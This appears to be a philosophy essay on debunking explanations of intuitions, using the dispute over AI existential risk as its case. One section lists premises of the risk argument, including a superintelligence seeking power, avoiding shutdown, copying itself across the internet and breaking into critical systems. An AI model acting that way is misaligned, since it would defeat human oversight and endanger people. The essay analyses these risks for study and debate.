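# Debunking explanations of intuitions and their use in arguments about AI risk

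## Intuitions, debunking explanations and the claim about AI risk

A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief or intuition in a way that implies they would hold it even if it were false. Philosophers use such explanations to argue that people should be less confident in a belief. In disputes about whether advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, each side offers such explanations for the other's views.

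Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, gives an everyday example. A woman with a hazy memory of 1990s video games thinks that the character Sonic collected gold coins. Sonic actually collected gold rings, and she has confused him with Mario, the hero of a different series, who collected coins. Once she learns about the mix-up, she should stop trusting her memory on this point, even if nobody has shown her that Sonic collected rings, because she would have remembered coins whatever Sonic collected.

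*Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives another case, in which a reader believes a book about events on a distant planet and then learns that the author wrote it as fiction, with no information about any distant planet. The reader ought to drop the belief. Nobody has shown that the events didn't happen, and a planet somewhere might match the novel by luck, but the reader no longer has any reason to think that one does.

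### What an intuition is

An intuition is a judgement that a claim seems true or false, made without conscious inference from stated reasons. For example, the claim that torturing a cat for fun is wrong simply seems true to most people who consider it. They could probably argue for it if pressed, but the argument would come after the judgement.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* sets out the main candidates: a belief that the person did not consciously infer from other beliefs, a tendency to believe something, or a separate kind of experience in which a proposition seems true. The last view has the clear advantage of accounting for intuitions that people have but do not believe. The entry compares these to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer. Someone who has measured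 the lines knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. Similarly, a person can accept a proof that an intuitive claim is false even though the claim still seems true.

The encyclopedia entry covers only the intuitions philosophers rely on in the armchair. It leaves out the hunches of experienced nurses and firefighters, who can often tell that a baby has an infection or which way a fire will spread without weighing the evidence step by step. Arguments about AI need a wider sense of "intuition" that includes such hunches. Whether a technology will kill everyone is a question about the world, and a person's immediate feeling that it will not is closer to a firefighter's hunch than to a judgement about cruelty to cats.

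### What makes an explanation a debunking one

Every belief has causes, so explaining what caused a belief does not by itself count against it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend Tom's child is a boy because White remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. The Sonic story is different because its proposed cause, a confusion between two characters, would have produced the same belief whatever Sonic collected.

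Korman finds a common structure in the debunking arguments that philosophers have made against beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour, religion and many other subjects. The first premise is that the facts in some area do not explain why people have the beliefs they have about it. The second is that anyone who recognises this should regard those beliefs as unjustified, or at least as less secure. In the moral case, for example, a debunker may argue that people think they must feed their children because ancestors who thought so left more descendants, and that this explanation works equally well whether or not there is any such duty. An opponent can reject the first premise by arguing that the duty does help to explain the belief, or accept the debunker's explanation and reject the second premise by denying that it makes the belief less secure.

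Philosophers most often reach for such an explanation when they already have a theory that they think is right and the theory has a consequence that strikes people as wrong. To explain away an intuition is to give a debunking explanation of an intuition that conflicts with a theory one accepts. Ichikawa separates this from biting the bullet, which means accepting the counterintuitive consequence without explaining why the contrary intuition arises. Someone who bites the bullet owes no psychology. Someone who claims to have explained an intuition away has made a factual claim about what goes on in other people's heads, and the claim may be false. (The full conditions for success are stricter than they look.)

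Outside philosophy, to debunk a claim usually means to show that it is false. A fact-checker who debunks a rumour about a vaccine produces the trial data, and research on debunking misinformation is mostly about how to make corrections last. A debunker in the philosophical sense explains why people believe the rumour, and may offer no evidence about the vaccine. Korman stresses that a debunking argument is not enough by itself to show that a belief is inaccurate. It can, however, support a separate argument for that conclusion by removing a reason people had for resisting it.

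### Undercutting and rebutting

The difference between these two uses of the word matches John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for believing something. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that a piece of evidence gives the belief, without showing that the belief is false.

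McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, illustrates rebutting and undercutting defeaters with one news story. You read on BuzzFeed that a public official got someone to lie under oath, and you believe it. If you then learn that two major newspapers have independently reported that the official did no such thing, you have a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that BuzzFeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with a personal interest, you have an undercutting defeater, which shows that the report was a poor guide to what the official did but gives no evidence about what the official did.

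An undercut belief may well be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line, then hears from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets could still be red, but the visitor should go back to whatever opinion about their colour was reasonable before looking.

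Successful debunking explanations supply undercutting defeaters. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, treat "undercut" and "debunk" as synonyms and offer an exact test. On their account, a justification fails when the person learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if the belief is false. For example, Carlos thinks that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, and then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade is no longer evidence that he is. This test makes debunking a question about probabilities, so we can ask how much a given explanation should reduce someone's confidence in a belief.

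### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that it will rain thinks rain has a one in five chance. This credence can also be expressed as odds of 1 to 4, since it is 0.2 for rain and 0.8 against.

New evidence should change a credence according to how well the evidence separates the two possibilities. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then reads:

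posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* starts with a doctor who has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has a disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. The patient is still more likely to be healthy than ill because the disease was improbable to begin with.

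Yeo treats an intuition like a test result. Suppose your credence in some moral claim starts at 0.5, and you think you would find the claim intuitive with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so having the intuition should raise your credence to 0.9. A debunker then persuades you that evolution would quite likely have given you this intuition even if the claim were false, which raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.8, and your credence should drop to about 0.64. The numbers are only illustrative, but a debunking explanation can be right in this way and still leave an intuition with some force.

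In the extreme case, you would be equally likely to have the intuition whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the intuition is no evidence about the claim and you should return to your prior. Yeo's undecided person goes back to 0.5, while a person who began at 0.02 would go back to 0.02. Yeo also points out that someone who never counted the intuition as evidence has no update to reverse.

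### The AI risk claim and the usual argument for it

The AI risk claim is the claim that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A person can think such a catastrophe unlikely and still accept the claim, since most people would call a one in ten chance of losing everything substantial. Writers have argued for it in many forms. A recent statement comes from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, who write mainly about rivalry between the United States and China. Their case for the danger of losing control comes down to five premises:

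1. Developers are likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few decades or sooner. AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable again, may follow quickly, because AI systems can help to design their successors.
2. A superintelligent system may have goals other than the ones its designers meant to give it. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and to very different behaviour afterwards.
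3. Almost whatever its goals are, the system will be better placed to achieve them if it has more power and resources and if nobody switches it off. It need not be hostile to people to harm them. It might simply use up things they need.
4. People could not stop a superintelligence that was working against them. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and bargain from there.
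5. Countries and companies that race to build superintelligence first will have less time to solve these problems, and rivalry will tempt them to cut corners.

Rendall and colleagues do not think any of this is inevitable. But they argue that the stakes are so high that even someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

The argument is older than the present generation of AI systems, and its parts have changed a little. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), set out a standard version to look for weaknesses in it. That version starts one step earlier, with the premise that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. The second premise is that the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. The third is that such systems could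 take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources. This version does not include competition between countries, which is central for Rendall and colleagues.

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, though superintelligence remains hypothetical.

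### The contrary intuition

Many people who hear this argument immediately feel that its conclusion cannot be right. Some dismiss it as science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to do the same because nobody has any experience of dealing with a superintelligence. Others reply that people have always predicted the end of the world and it has never come. Other people find no fault with the argument and say they accept it, but carry on as before. The term "resistance" covers both rejecting the AI risk claim and accepting it in words without letting it affect one's feelings or actions.

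Some people give reasons for their resistance. Rendall and colleagues discuss the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This reply addresses Fearon's argument, and he can respond to it. But it may also explain the resistance of people who have only the feeling and no worked-out objection. Perhaps they cannot picture the catastrophe and mistake this for a sign that it will not happen, much as the woman with the hazy memory mistakes Mario's coins for Sonic's.

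If that diagnosis is correct, people would feel that AI catastrophe was absurd whether or not it was coming. The feeling would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence of safety, and people would have to judge the AI risk claim on the five premises and whatever other evidence they have. The diagnosis would not answer a sceptic who doubts the premises for stated reasons, such as the time it takes to turn even brilliant ideas into working products. It is also so far only a guess about psychology. People might instead find the claim absurd because they have heard many predictions of doom and correctly noticed that such predictions fail, in which case the feeling would be some evidence against the claim. Sceptics can also offer explanations of where the intuitions of people who fear AI come from. The question is whether explaining the origin of the sense that AI will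 not end the world justifies setting it aside, and whether an explanation good enough to do that would also discredit the fear of AI.

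## What it takes to explain an intuition away

It is easy to propose a psychological explanation of an intuition without checking it. Ichikawa sets three conditions that a successful explanation must meet:

1. The psychological claim it relies on is true.
2. The claim predicts the intuition.
3. The explanation does not depend on the intuition's being true.

The Sonic explanation meets all of them for anyone who really has confused Sonic with Mario.

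An explanation that met only the first two conditions might support an intuition instead of undermining it. People think that 7 + 5 is 12 because they can add and because 7 + 5 is 12. This explanation is true and predicts what they think, but it does not explain the thought away. Ichikawa adds that an explanation does not explain an intuition away if it makes the intuition very likely, but not certain, to be true.

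Ichikawa states the third condition most precisely in terms of sensitivity. A belief or intuition is sensitive if the person would not have it if it were false. A successful explanation must imply that the intuition is insensitive, meaning that the person would have it even if it were false. This is hard to apply to claims that could not have been otherwise, such as those of mathematics, because it is unclear what to imagine when asked what you would think if 7 + 5 were not 12. Ichikawa acknowledges the difficulty but trusts that such questions still make intuitive sense.

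He also doubts that the three conditions are enough. Suppose you have seen many emeralds, all green, and conclude that all emeralds are green. Someone points out that you generalised from the emeralds you had seen, and that you would have done the same even if one still in the ground were another colour. This explanation is true, predicts your belief, and does not depend on all emeralds being green. But if the explanation discredited your belief, it would also discredit most of what people learn from experience.

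The question "would you still believe it if it were false?" brings to mind only one way in which the belief that all emeralds are green could be false, which is that there is a single exception somewhere. Ten green emeralds are almost no evidence against that, but they are strong evidence against many of the other ways. For example, if only half of all emeralds were green, the chance that ten picked at random would all be green would be 1 in 1,024. If all emeralds are green, that result is certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1.

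### Finding out whether the psychological claim is true

People's own reports are a poor guide to where their intuitions come from. In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues in an interview that people typically have no access to the causes of their intuitions and make up a story when someone asks. He describes an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, who asked people how much compensation to give a man shot in the arm during a grocery store robbery. Some heard that it happened in his regular store, while others heard that he had gone to a new store because his usual one was closed, which makes the story more poignant. This detail changed the median award by $100,000, although people do not regard poignancy as a good reason for a larger award. The researchers could discover this only by giving the two versions to different people.

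Ichikawa asks for less than this. He thinks going through a number of examples is often enough, because a general claim about what people find intuitive makes predictions that anyone can check. Some of the explanations that philosophers have offered fail even this test.

### Safety and sensitivity

Many people are drawn to the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity, where a belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Ernest Sosa rejects this idea, and his explanation of its appeal is fairly good. He proposed that knowledge requires safety, where a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. The two conditions sound alike, so people can mistake one for the other, but a belief can be safe without being sensitive. For example, you believe that no scientist is feeding false experiences to your brain. This belief is not sensitive, because you would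 still hold it if a scientist were doing so. But it may be safe, if nothing like that could easily have happened.

Sosa suggests that people notice that knowledge requires safety and mistake this for the claim that it requires sensitivity. The two conditions are contrapositives, meaning that one has the form "if A were so, B would be so" and the other "if B were not so, A would not be so". People tend to treat such pairs as equivalent, but they aren't always. For example, if a tap were leaking, it would not be both leaking and tightly closed. The contrapositive is the absurd claim that if a tap were both leaking and tightly closed, it would not be leaking.

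Ichikawa finds it plausible that many people confuse contrapositives of this kind, since it takes some cleverness to find a case like the tap. Such confusion would also clearly lead people to have the intuition. An opponent could reply that people treat the pairs as equivalent because they are equivalent, which would make the intuition correct, but would then have to account for the tap case.

### Junk knowledge

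John Hawthorne's explanation concerns a stranger case. You read in *The Times* that Manchester United won. *The Times* is reliable and right this time, so you know that United won. You also know that *The Guardian* reported the result, but you have not seen its report. It follows that either both papers correctly reported a win or *The Guardian* made a mistake. Hawthorne's theory implies that you know this, because you can infer it from things you know, but intuitively you do not know it.

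Hawthorne calls such knowledge junk. An "either/or" claim is junk if you know it only because you know one of its halves. If a friend tells you that she will go to either Paris or Rome, and you later learn that she is not going to Paris, you can conclude that she is going to Rome. You can't use the claim about the newspapers this way. If you opened *The Guardian* and read that United had lost, you would start to wonder whether *The Times* was wrong, rather than conclude that *The Guardian* had made a mistake. Hawthorne suggests that people see that junk knowledge is useless and wrongly infer that it is not knowledge.

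The explanation would succeed if people generally denied that junk knowledge is knowledge, as Hawthorne claims. But Ichikawa knows that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and therefore knows that Obama was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island. The latter is obviously junk, since someone who learned that Obama was not born in Hawaii would not conclude that he was born in Rhode Island. It is odd to say that Ichikawa knows it, but it still seems true, so Hawthorne's psychological claim is false as it stands.

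Hawthorne could narrow the claim to say that people deny knowledge only of junk that brings some possibility of error to mind, such as a mistake in a newspaper. This would fit both examples. But Hawthorne is arguing against contextualists, who think that the standard for "knowing" something can rise when a conversation draws attention to ways of being wrong. A contextualist can accept the narrower claim and add that people are right to deny knowledge in these cases. Hawthorne cannot assume that these people are mistaken, because that is what he and the contextualist disagree about.

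The broad version did not have this problem. Both sides agree that people have some junk knowledge, so a habit of denying all of it would have to be an error. Ichikawa sees a general danger for anyone who repairs an explanation after a counterexample. Each restriction makes the generalisation more likely to be true, but the narrower generalisation may no longer describe something everyone would call a mistake. The explanation then persuades only people who already accept the theory.

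### The bank case

Jason Stanley faces a similar difficulty. Hannah and her wife Sarah must deposit their pay by Saturday, because they have a payment coming due and little money in their account. Hannah phones Bill to ask whether the bank will be open on Saturday, and he says it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Hannah tells Sarah that banks sometimes change their hours, so Bill doesn't really know it will be open, and she seems to be right.

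Stanley holds that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for that person. Nothing is at stake for Bill, so on this theory Hannah is wrong to deny that he knows. To explain away the intuition that she is right, Stanley suggests that she is really interested in whether Bill's evidence would be enough for knowledge if he were in her position. It would not be, and people go along with her denial because they see that she is right about that.

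This explanation depends on the general psychological claim that when people ask one question to find out the answer to a second, and the answer to the second is no, both they and onlookers come to feel that the answer to the first is also no. In Ichikawa's counterexample, he is getting dressed and asks you whether he looks "hip and awesome" because he wants to impress his fashionable friend Katherine. Without looking, you tell him that Katherine is in a bad mood and that no outfit will impress her. This doesn't make him feel that he looks bad. He still has no idea how he looks, and onlookers can see that he looks fine.

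Stanley could restrict the claim to questions about knowledge. But then a contextualist could again agree with it and say that Hannah is right because the standard for knowing has risen in her conversation.

### Killing, letting die and loss aversion

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, starts from experimental psychology instead. She examines the intuition that killing is worse than letting die, which is a problem for consequentialists, who hold that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. Suppose you can save either five people who are drowning in one place or one person who is drowning in another. Saving the five seems right. Then suppose you can reach the five only by driving over someone who is trapped on the road. Driving over that person seems wrong, although both choices are between one death and five.

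Horowitz draws on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed as a description of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and a change of wording can move that point. Ichikawa gives her example of two offers:

| You first receive | Sure option | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
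| $300 | Take another $100 and end with $400 | Win $200 or nothing and end with $500 or $300 |
| $500 | Give back $100 and end with $400 | Give back $200 or nothing and end with $300 or $500 |

Both offers are a choice between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Yet most people take the sure $100 when they start with $300, and most gamble when they start with $500. Kahneman and Tversky's own version also used two equivalent offers, but people started with $1,000 or $2,000. In the results that FA Magazine reprints, 84% of those who started with $1,000 took a sure gain of $500, while 69% of those who started with $2,000 gambled to avoid a sure loss of $500.

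The moral intuition is supposed to come from loss aversion, the tendency to count losses for more than gains of the same size. When six people are drowning, the neutral point is six deaths. Every rescue is a gain, and saving five is a larger gain than saving one. In the road case, the neutral point is that the person on the road lives and the five drown. Driving on loses one life and gains five, and the lost life counts for more than each life gained. The person on the road therefore seems to matter more than the lone swimmer, whether or not killing is really worse than letting die.

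Ichikawa thinks this explanation meets all three conditions, but he does not think it establishes consequentialism, which may conflict with other intuitions that loss aversion does not explain. Horowitz took no official position on whether there is a moral difference between the cases, and she thought it was an empirical question how often psychologists could explain philosophers' intuitions in this way.

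### Doubts about the loss-aversion explanation

The money example turns out to support a different part of prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, distinguish loss aversion from diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Let v(x) be the value that a person places on a gain or loss of x dollars. If we leave aside the adjustments that the theory makes to probabilities, the two typical choices are:

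v(100) > ½ v(200)

v(−100) < ½ v(−200)

Diminishing sensitivity explains both choices. A gain of $100 feels more than half as good as a gain of $200, so people take the sure $100 over an even chance of $200. A loss of $100 feels more than half as bad as a loss of $200, so people risk an even chance of losing $200 to avoid a sure loss of $100. Loss aversion makes no difference here. If every loss counted double, losing $100 would still feel more than half as bad as losing $200, and people would still gamble. Tversky and Kahneman have separate evidence for loss aversion, such as people's common reluctance to accept a fair bet on a coin toss. So the bias Horowitz needs may well be real, but the two offers of money do not demonstrate it.

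Loss aversion is also probably too weak to predict the intuition. If a life lost counts twice as much as a life gained, driving over the person on the road scores 5 − 2 = 3 and staying put scores 0. Driving on still comes out ahead, though by less than it would without loss aversion. For it to seem wrong, a life lost would have to count more than five times as much as a life gained, unless the fifth life saved counts for much less than the first.

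A loss-aversion weight of about two fits one experiment quite well. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe an earlier study of theirs in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. People who were reluctant to vaccinate would accept, on average, a death rate from the vaccine of about 5 in 10,000, half the risk from the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Baron and Ritov point out that loss aversion cannot explain that refusal unless gains count for nothing. The refusal to drive over one person to save five looks closer to refusing any vaccine risk than to the average response.

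Kamm (2007), in *Intricate ethics*, recognises that Kahneman's work threatens moral distinctions like the one between doing and allowing harm. Her reply, as Colombo (2018) sets it out in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, is that losses and gains are facts about how people end up, while killing and letting die are different ways for an agent to bring an outcome about. To show that the moral distinction is only loss aversion, a debunker would need two cases that differ only in whether the agent does or allows harm, with losses and gains held equal. If the intuition then disappeared, the debunker would be right. Colombo thinks nobody has produced such a pair.

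Baron and Ritov tried something similar with money, asking 62 students to compare two shareholders who ended up with the same disappointing result, one by switching shares and one by keeping them. Forty-two students thought the one who had done nothing would feel better, and the number was the same whether both shareholders had made a profit or both had made a loss. The difference between acting and not acting therefore did not depend on whether the shareholders gained or lost money overall. But the study was about regret over investments, and Baron and Ritov still thought loss aversion explained some of their other findings.

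Colombo goes further than Kamm and reverses the explanation, suggesting that the moral distinction between killing and letting die causes the effect of the wording. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by how many people "will die", 78% chose the gamble. Colombo suggests that the wording about deaths makes people see the certain option as killing 400 people, while the wording about saving people makes them see it as rescuing 200 and letting the others die.

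A simple change to the wording might test this. *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, replies to a similar proposal by specifying that 400 people will die "of the disease". The author expects most people to keep choosing the gamble, even though this wording makes it plain that the programme doesn't kill anyone. A commenter objected that adopting the programme could still sound like the cause of the deaths, and the author suggested saying that 400 people will "still" die. These are guesses about how people would respond. A more obvious limitation of Colombo's explanation is that people make the same switch between safety and gambling when only money is at stake.

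Other philosophers accept more of the psychology but dispute what follows from it. Van Roojen (1999) argues in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* that Horowitz misunderstands the role that reflection on our intuitive judgements plays in moral thinking. Someone who learns about loss aversion can ask whether the difference between killing and letting die still seems important on reflection. If it does, the debunker has to explain that judgement too.

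Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) observe that the intuition is self-serving, because people who feel responsible only for the harm they cause need not worry about those they fail to help. This is a rival debunking explanation, which a defender of the intuition would still have to answer after refuting the appeal to loss aversion.

### Whether a theorist has to explain intuitions away

Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that they have good independent arguments for their theories and should not also have to explain the psychology of people who disagree. Ichikawa has some sympathy with this. They would then be biting the bullet, accepting that their theories conflict with some intuitions without explaining those intuitions away, which he thinks is often legitimate. Philosophers who study knowledge are trying to find out what it is, not why people have the intuitions about it that they do. Physicists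 regularly contradict popular beliefs, and nobody expects them to explain how each false belief arose. A theory gains a little support from explaining an intuition, as it would from explaining any other fact, but philosophers defending a theory of how names refer to people have no special duty to explain why some readers misjudge an example.

This seems right if the intuition never had much weight as evidence. If it did, a theorist who rejects it has to say why the other evidence is stronger, and a debunking explanation is one way to do so. Andow (2021) argues that some of philosophers' habits are easier to understand if philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Working to explain intuitions away could well be one of these habits.

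Sosa gives a more pressing reason to want an explanation. He uses the example of Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Most philosophers judge that the person lacks knowledge, but Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich produced survey data suggesting that East Asians are less likely than Westerners to agree. Sosa disputes that the disagreement is real, but argues that if it is, those who think they are right ought to explain why so many others are wrong. Unless the others' circumstances or abilities differ in some way, it is hard to believe that one's own side is able to recognise knowledge and has not just been lucky.

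Stich draws a much stronger conclusion. Philosophers have assumed for 2,500 years that people from different cultures share their intuitions. If that assumption is false and philosophers cannot explain the disagreement, Stich argues, a great deal of philosophy belongs in "the rubbish bin". Ichikawa suspects that Sosa would not go that far, since a person can have doubts without rejecting everything.

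Ichikawa answers both with an imaginary survey. Suppose it showed that East Asians were more likely than Westerners to think that the Earth is less than a million years old. He would not know why, but he would conclude that many respondents were wrong, and he would remain just as sure of the Earth's age. One might object that these respondents lack the geological evidence, whereas everyone who hears a Gettier case has all the facts. Ichikawa replies that people who have all the facts can still get the answer wrong. In one experiment, most people judged that Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the mistake were more common in one culture than another, we could trust the laws of probability without first explaining the difference.

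These examples favour Ichikawa partly because other evidence can settle them. Geologists can date rocks, and anyone can check the Linda problem by counting bank tellers. For Gettier cases, he appeals to his training in philosophy and his contact with other experts, which is weaker support if philosophical training mostly teaches students to share their teachers' intuitions. Sosa's demand therefore has much more force against people whose main evidence is that a claim seems true to them than against people who can check the answer in some other way.

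An explanation is also more useful to people who have not made up their minds. Someone torn between saving more lives and refusing to kill might reasonably give the refusal less weight if Horowitz is right about its source. An explanation can even sway someone whom direct evidence has not. Ichikawa imagines being in love with a woman whom a friend considers untrustworthy. He has looked into her eyes and is sure of her, and nothing the friend says about her changes his mind. The friend may do better to remind him that he tends to fall in love with women whether or not they are trustworthy, and then trusts them anyway.

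## When the cause of a belief counts against it

The man in love could complain that he wanted to know whether the woman is trustworthy, and his friend told him something about himself instead. He could accuse the friend of the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin rather than by the reasons for and against it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives an example of the fallacy. Karl Marx may have suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and some people have speculated that it caused his views on alienation. Even if they are right, this does not count against the views, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons.

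An argument commits the genetic fallacy if it concludes that a belief is false merely because of how people came to hold it. For example, a god could exist even if people first believed in one for bad reasons. Nietzsche nonetheless called historical refutation the definitive kind, and thought that belief in God falls away once we know how it arose. An argument also commits the fallacy if it ignores support that the explanation doesn't undermine, as in Marx's case.

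Both mistakes can be avoided. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe. The coin has no connection with the bridge, so once she realises that she has nothing else to go on, she should give up the belief. Her belief is unjustified, but the bridge may still be safe. Likewise, the friend's reminder is legitimate if the man has only his feelings to go on. But if the woman has also twice returned his lost wallet, the reminder doesn't weaken that evidence.

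### Kahane's schema

Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument as follows, where S is a person and p is what S believes:

1. Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. Therefore, S's belief that p is unjustified.

A process is off track if it does not track the truth. Besides the coin toss, Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and who would still think so if he did the exact opposite. S must also find out about the process, because on some views of justification a person who has no idea that an off-track process shaped her belief is still justified in holding it. On any plausible view, she is not justified in keeping it once she knows.

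The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the full explanation of any belief includes factors that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a more talented musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not discredit his belief. To discredit a belief, an off-track process has to explain it in a way that rules out any role for factors that track the truth. Marx's illness would not do that if it merely drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe.

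The illness might also have produced the belief at first and then led Marx to look for reasons, and the reasons he found kept him believing. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. He distinguishes it from post hoc rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also shapes which reasons a person finds convincing. The two can look much the same from outside, so a debunker who knows only how a belief began can't tell whether it is still defective.

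In one of Kahane's examples, the off-track process affects a whole profession. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked, and most philosophers take people's reluctance to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates don't find the example convincing, and that few of them go on to graduate school. The profession might therefore agree about the machine whether or not the objection was any good. This weakens the argument that so many philosophers can't be wrong, but it doesn't weaken any reasons an individual philosopher can give.

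Kahane argues that we can't always ignore where a belief came from and examine only the reasons for it, because reasons eventually run out, especially in questions of value. It is hard to see, for example, what further principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. If a belief is supported only by an intuition and that intuition loses its force, there is usually little point in looking for another justification, because we look for further support when we already have some reason to think a view is true.

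Other support may depend on the same intuition. For example, a philosopher might defend an intuition about a particular case by appealing to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But if she accepts the categorical imperative because it fits intuitions like this one, it gives her no independent support.

Kahane relies on readers' intuitive grasp of what "off track" means. Other philosophers have tried to define what makes an explanation undermining, but most of their definitions have counterexamples.

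### Insensitivity

The doting mother's belief is insensitive because she would hold it even if it were false. This suggests that an explanation undermines a belief by showing that the belief is insensitive. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, thinks Kahane has this in mind.

White's objection to the proposal, which Egeland endorses, concerns a jury. The jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and the defendant's DNA on the murder weapon, and they rightly conclude that he is guilty. If they are justified in believing this, they must also be justified in rejecting the wild conspiracy theory that someone framed him and planted all the evidence. Yet if the conspiracy theory were true, the jurors would have the same evidence and still reject it. Their belief that there was no conspiracy is therefore insensitive, but it seems reasonable. So learning that a belief is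 insensitive cannot always be enough to undermine it.

A belief can also clearly lose its support when nobody can show that it is insensitive. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke describe Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant belonged to the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who tell as many people as they can that a proof exists, without knowing or caring whether it does. Fred should stop relying on what he heard, even though it is hard to say whether any mathematical belief is sensitive.

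Korman and Locke use this case mainly against the idea that debunking works by showing that a belief is unsafe, meaning that the person could easily have been wrong. As long as Fred accepts the theorem, he will think it couldn't easily have been false. The Society had also singled him out, and it always persuades its targets, so he couldn't easily have failed to believe it. His belief will therefore seem safe to him. Egeland has a simpler counterexample to safety, in which a mother plans to tell her daughter that storks bring babies but surprises herself by telling the truth. The girl could easily have ended up with a false belief, but her true belief seems justified.

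### Process debunking and best-explanation debunking

Richard Joyce proposed that a belief loses its justification when we discover that we can completely explain why we hold it without presupposing that it is true. Shaun Nichols calls this best-explanation debunking and raises two objections, which Egeland reports. In his first example, you believe that you will go to work at 8 a.m. tomorrow, and your present intentions and expectations completely explain this belief. The explanation does not presuppose that you will get there, since the trains might be on strike, but your belief is still justified. His second example is the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who believed that heat is a fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, so no correct explanation of his belief could presuppose that it does. Lavoisier's belief could still have been justified if he had good evidence.

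Nichols prefers process debunking, in which one argues that a belief is unjustified because an unreliable or otherwise defective psychological process produced it. Alvin Goldman's list of defective processes includes confused reasoning, wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, mere hunches and hasty generalisation. Freud's argument about religion is an example of process debunking. He observed that a benevolent creator, a moral order in the universe and an afterlife are exactly what we are bound to wish for, and he took this as a sign that people believe in them because they wish for them. Process debunking also gives the right results about the commuter and Lavoisier, because neither planning a journey nor weighing experimental evidence is a defective process.

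Egeland objects that "defective" explains too little. Nichols does not say whether these processes are defective because they are unreliable or because the evidence does not support the beliefs they produce. Goldman's list also needs some care, since a firefighter's hunch about a fire, for example, deserves more trust than a passer-by's.

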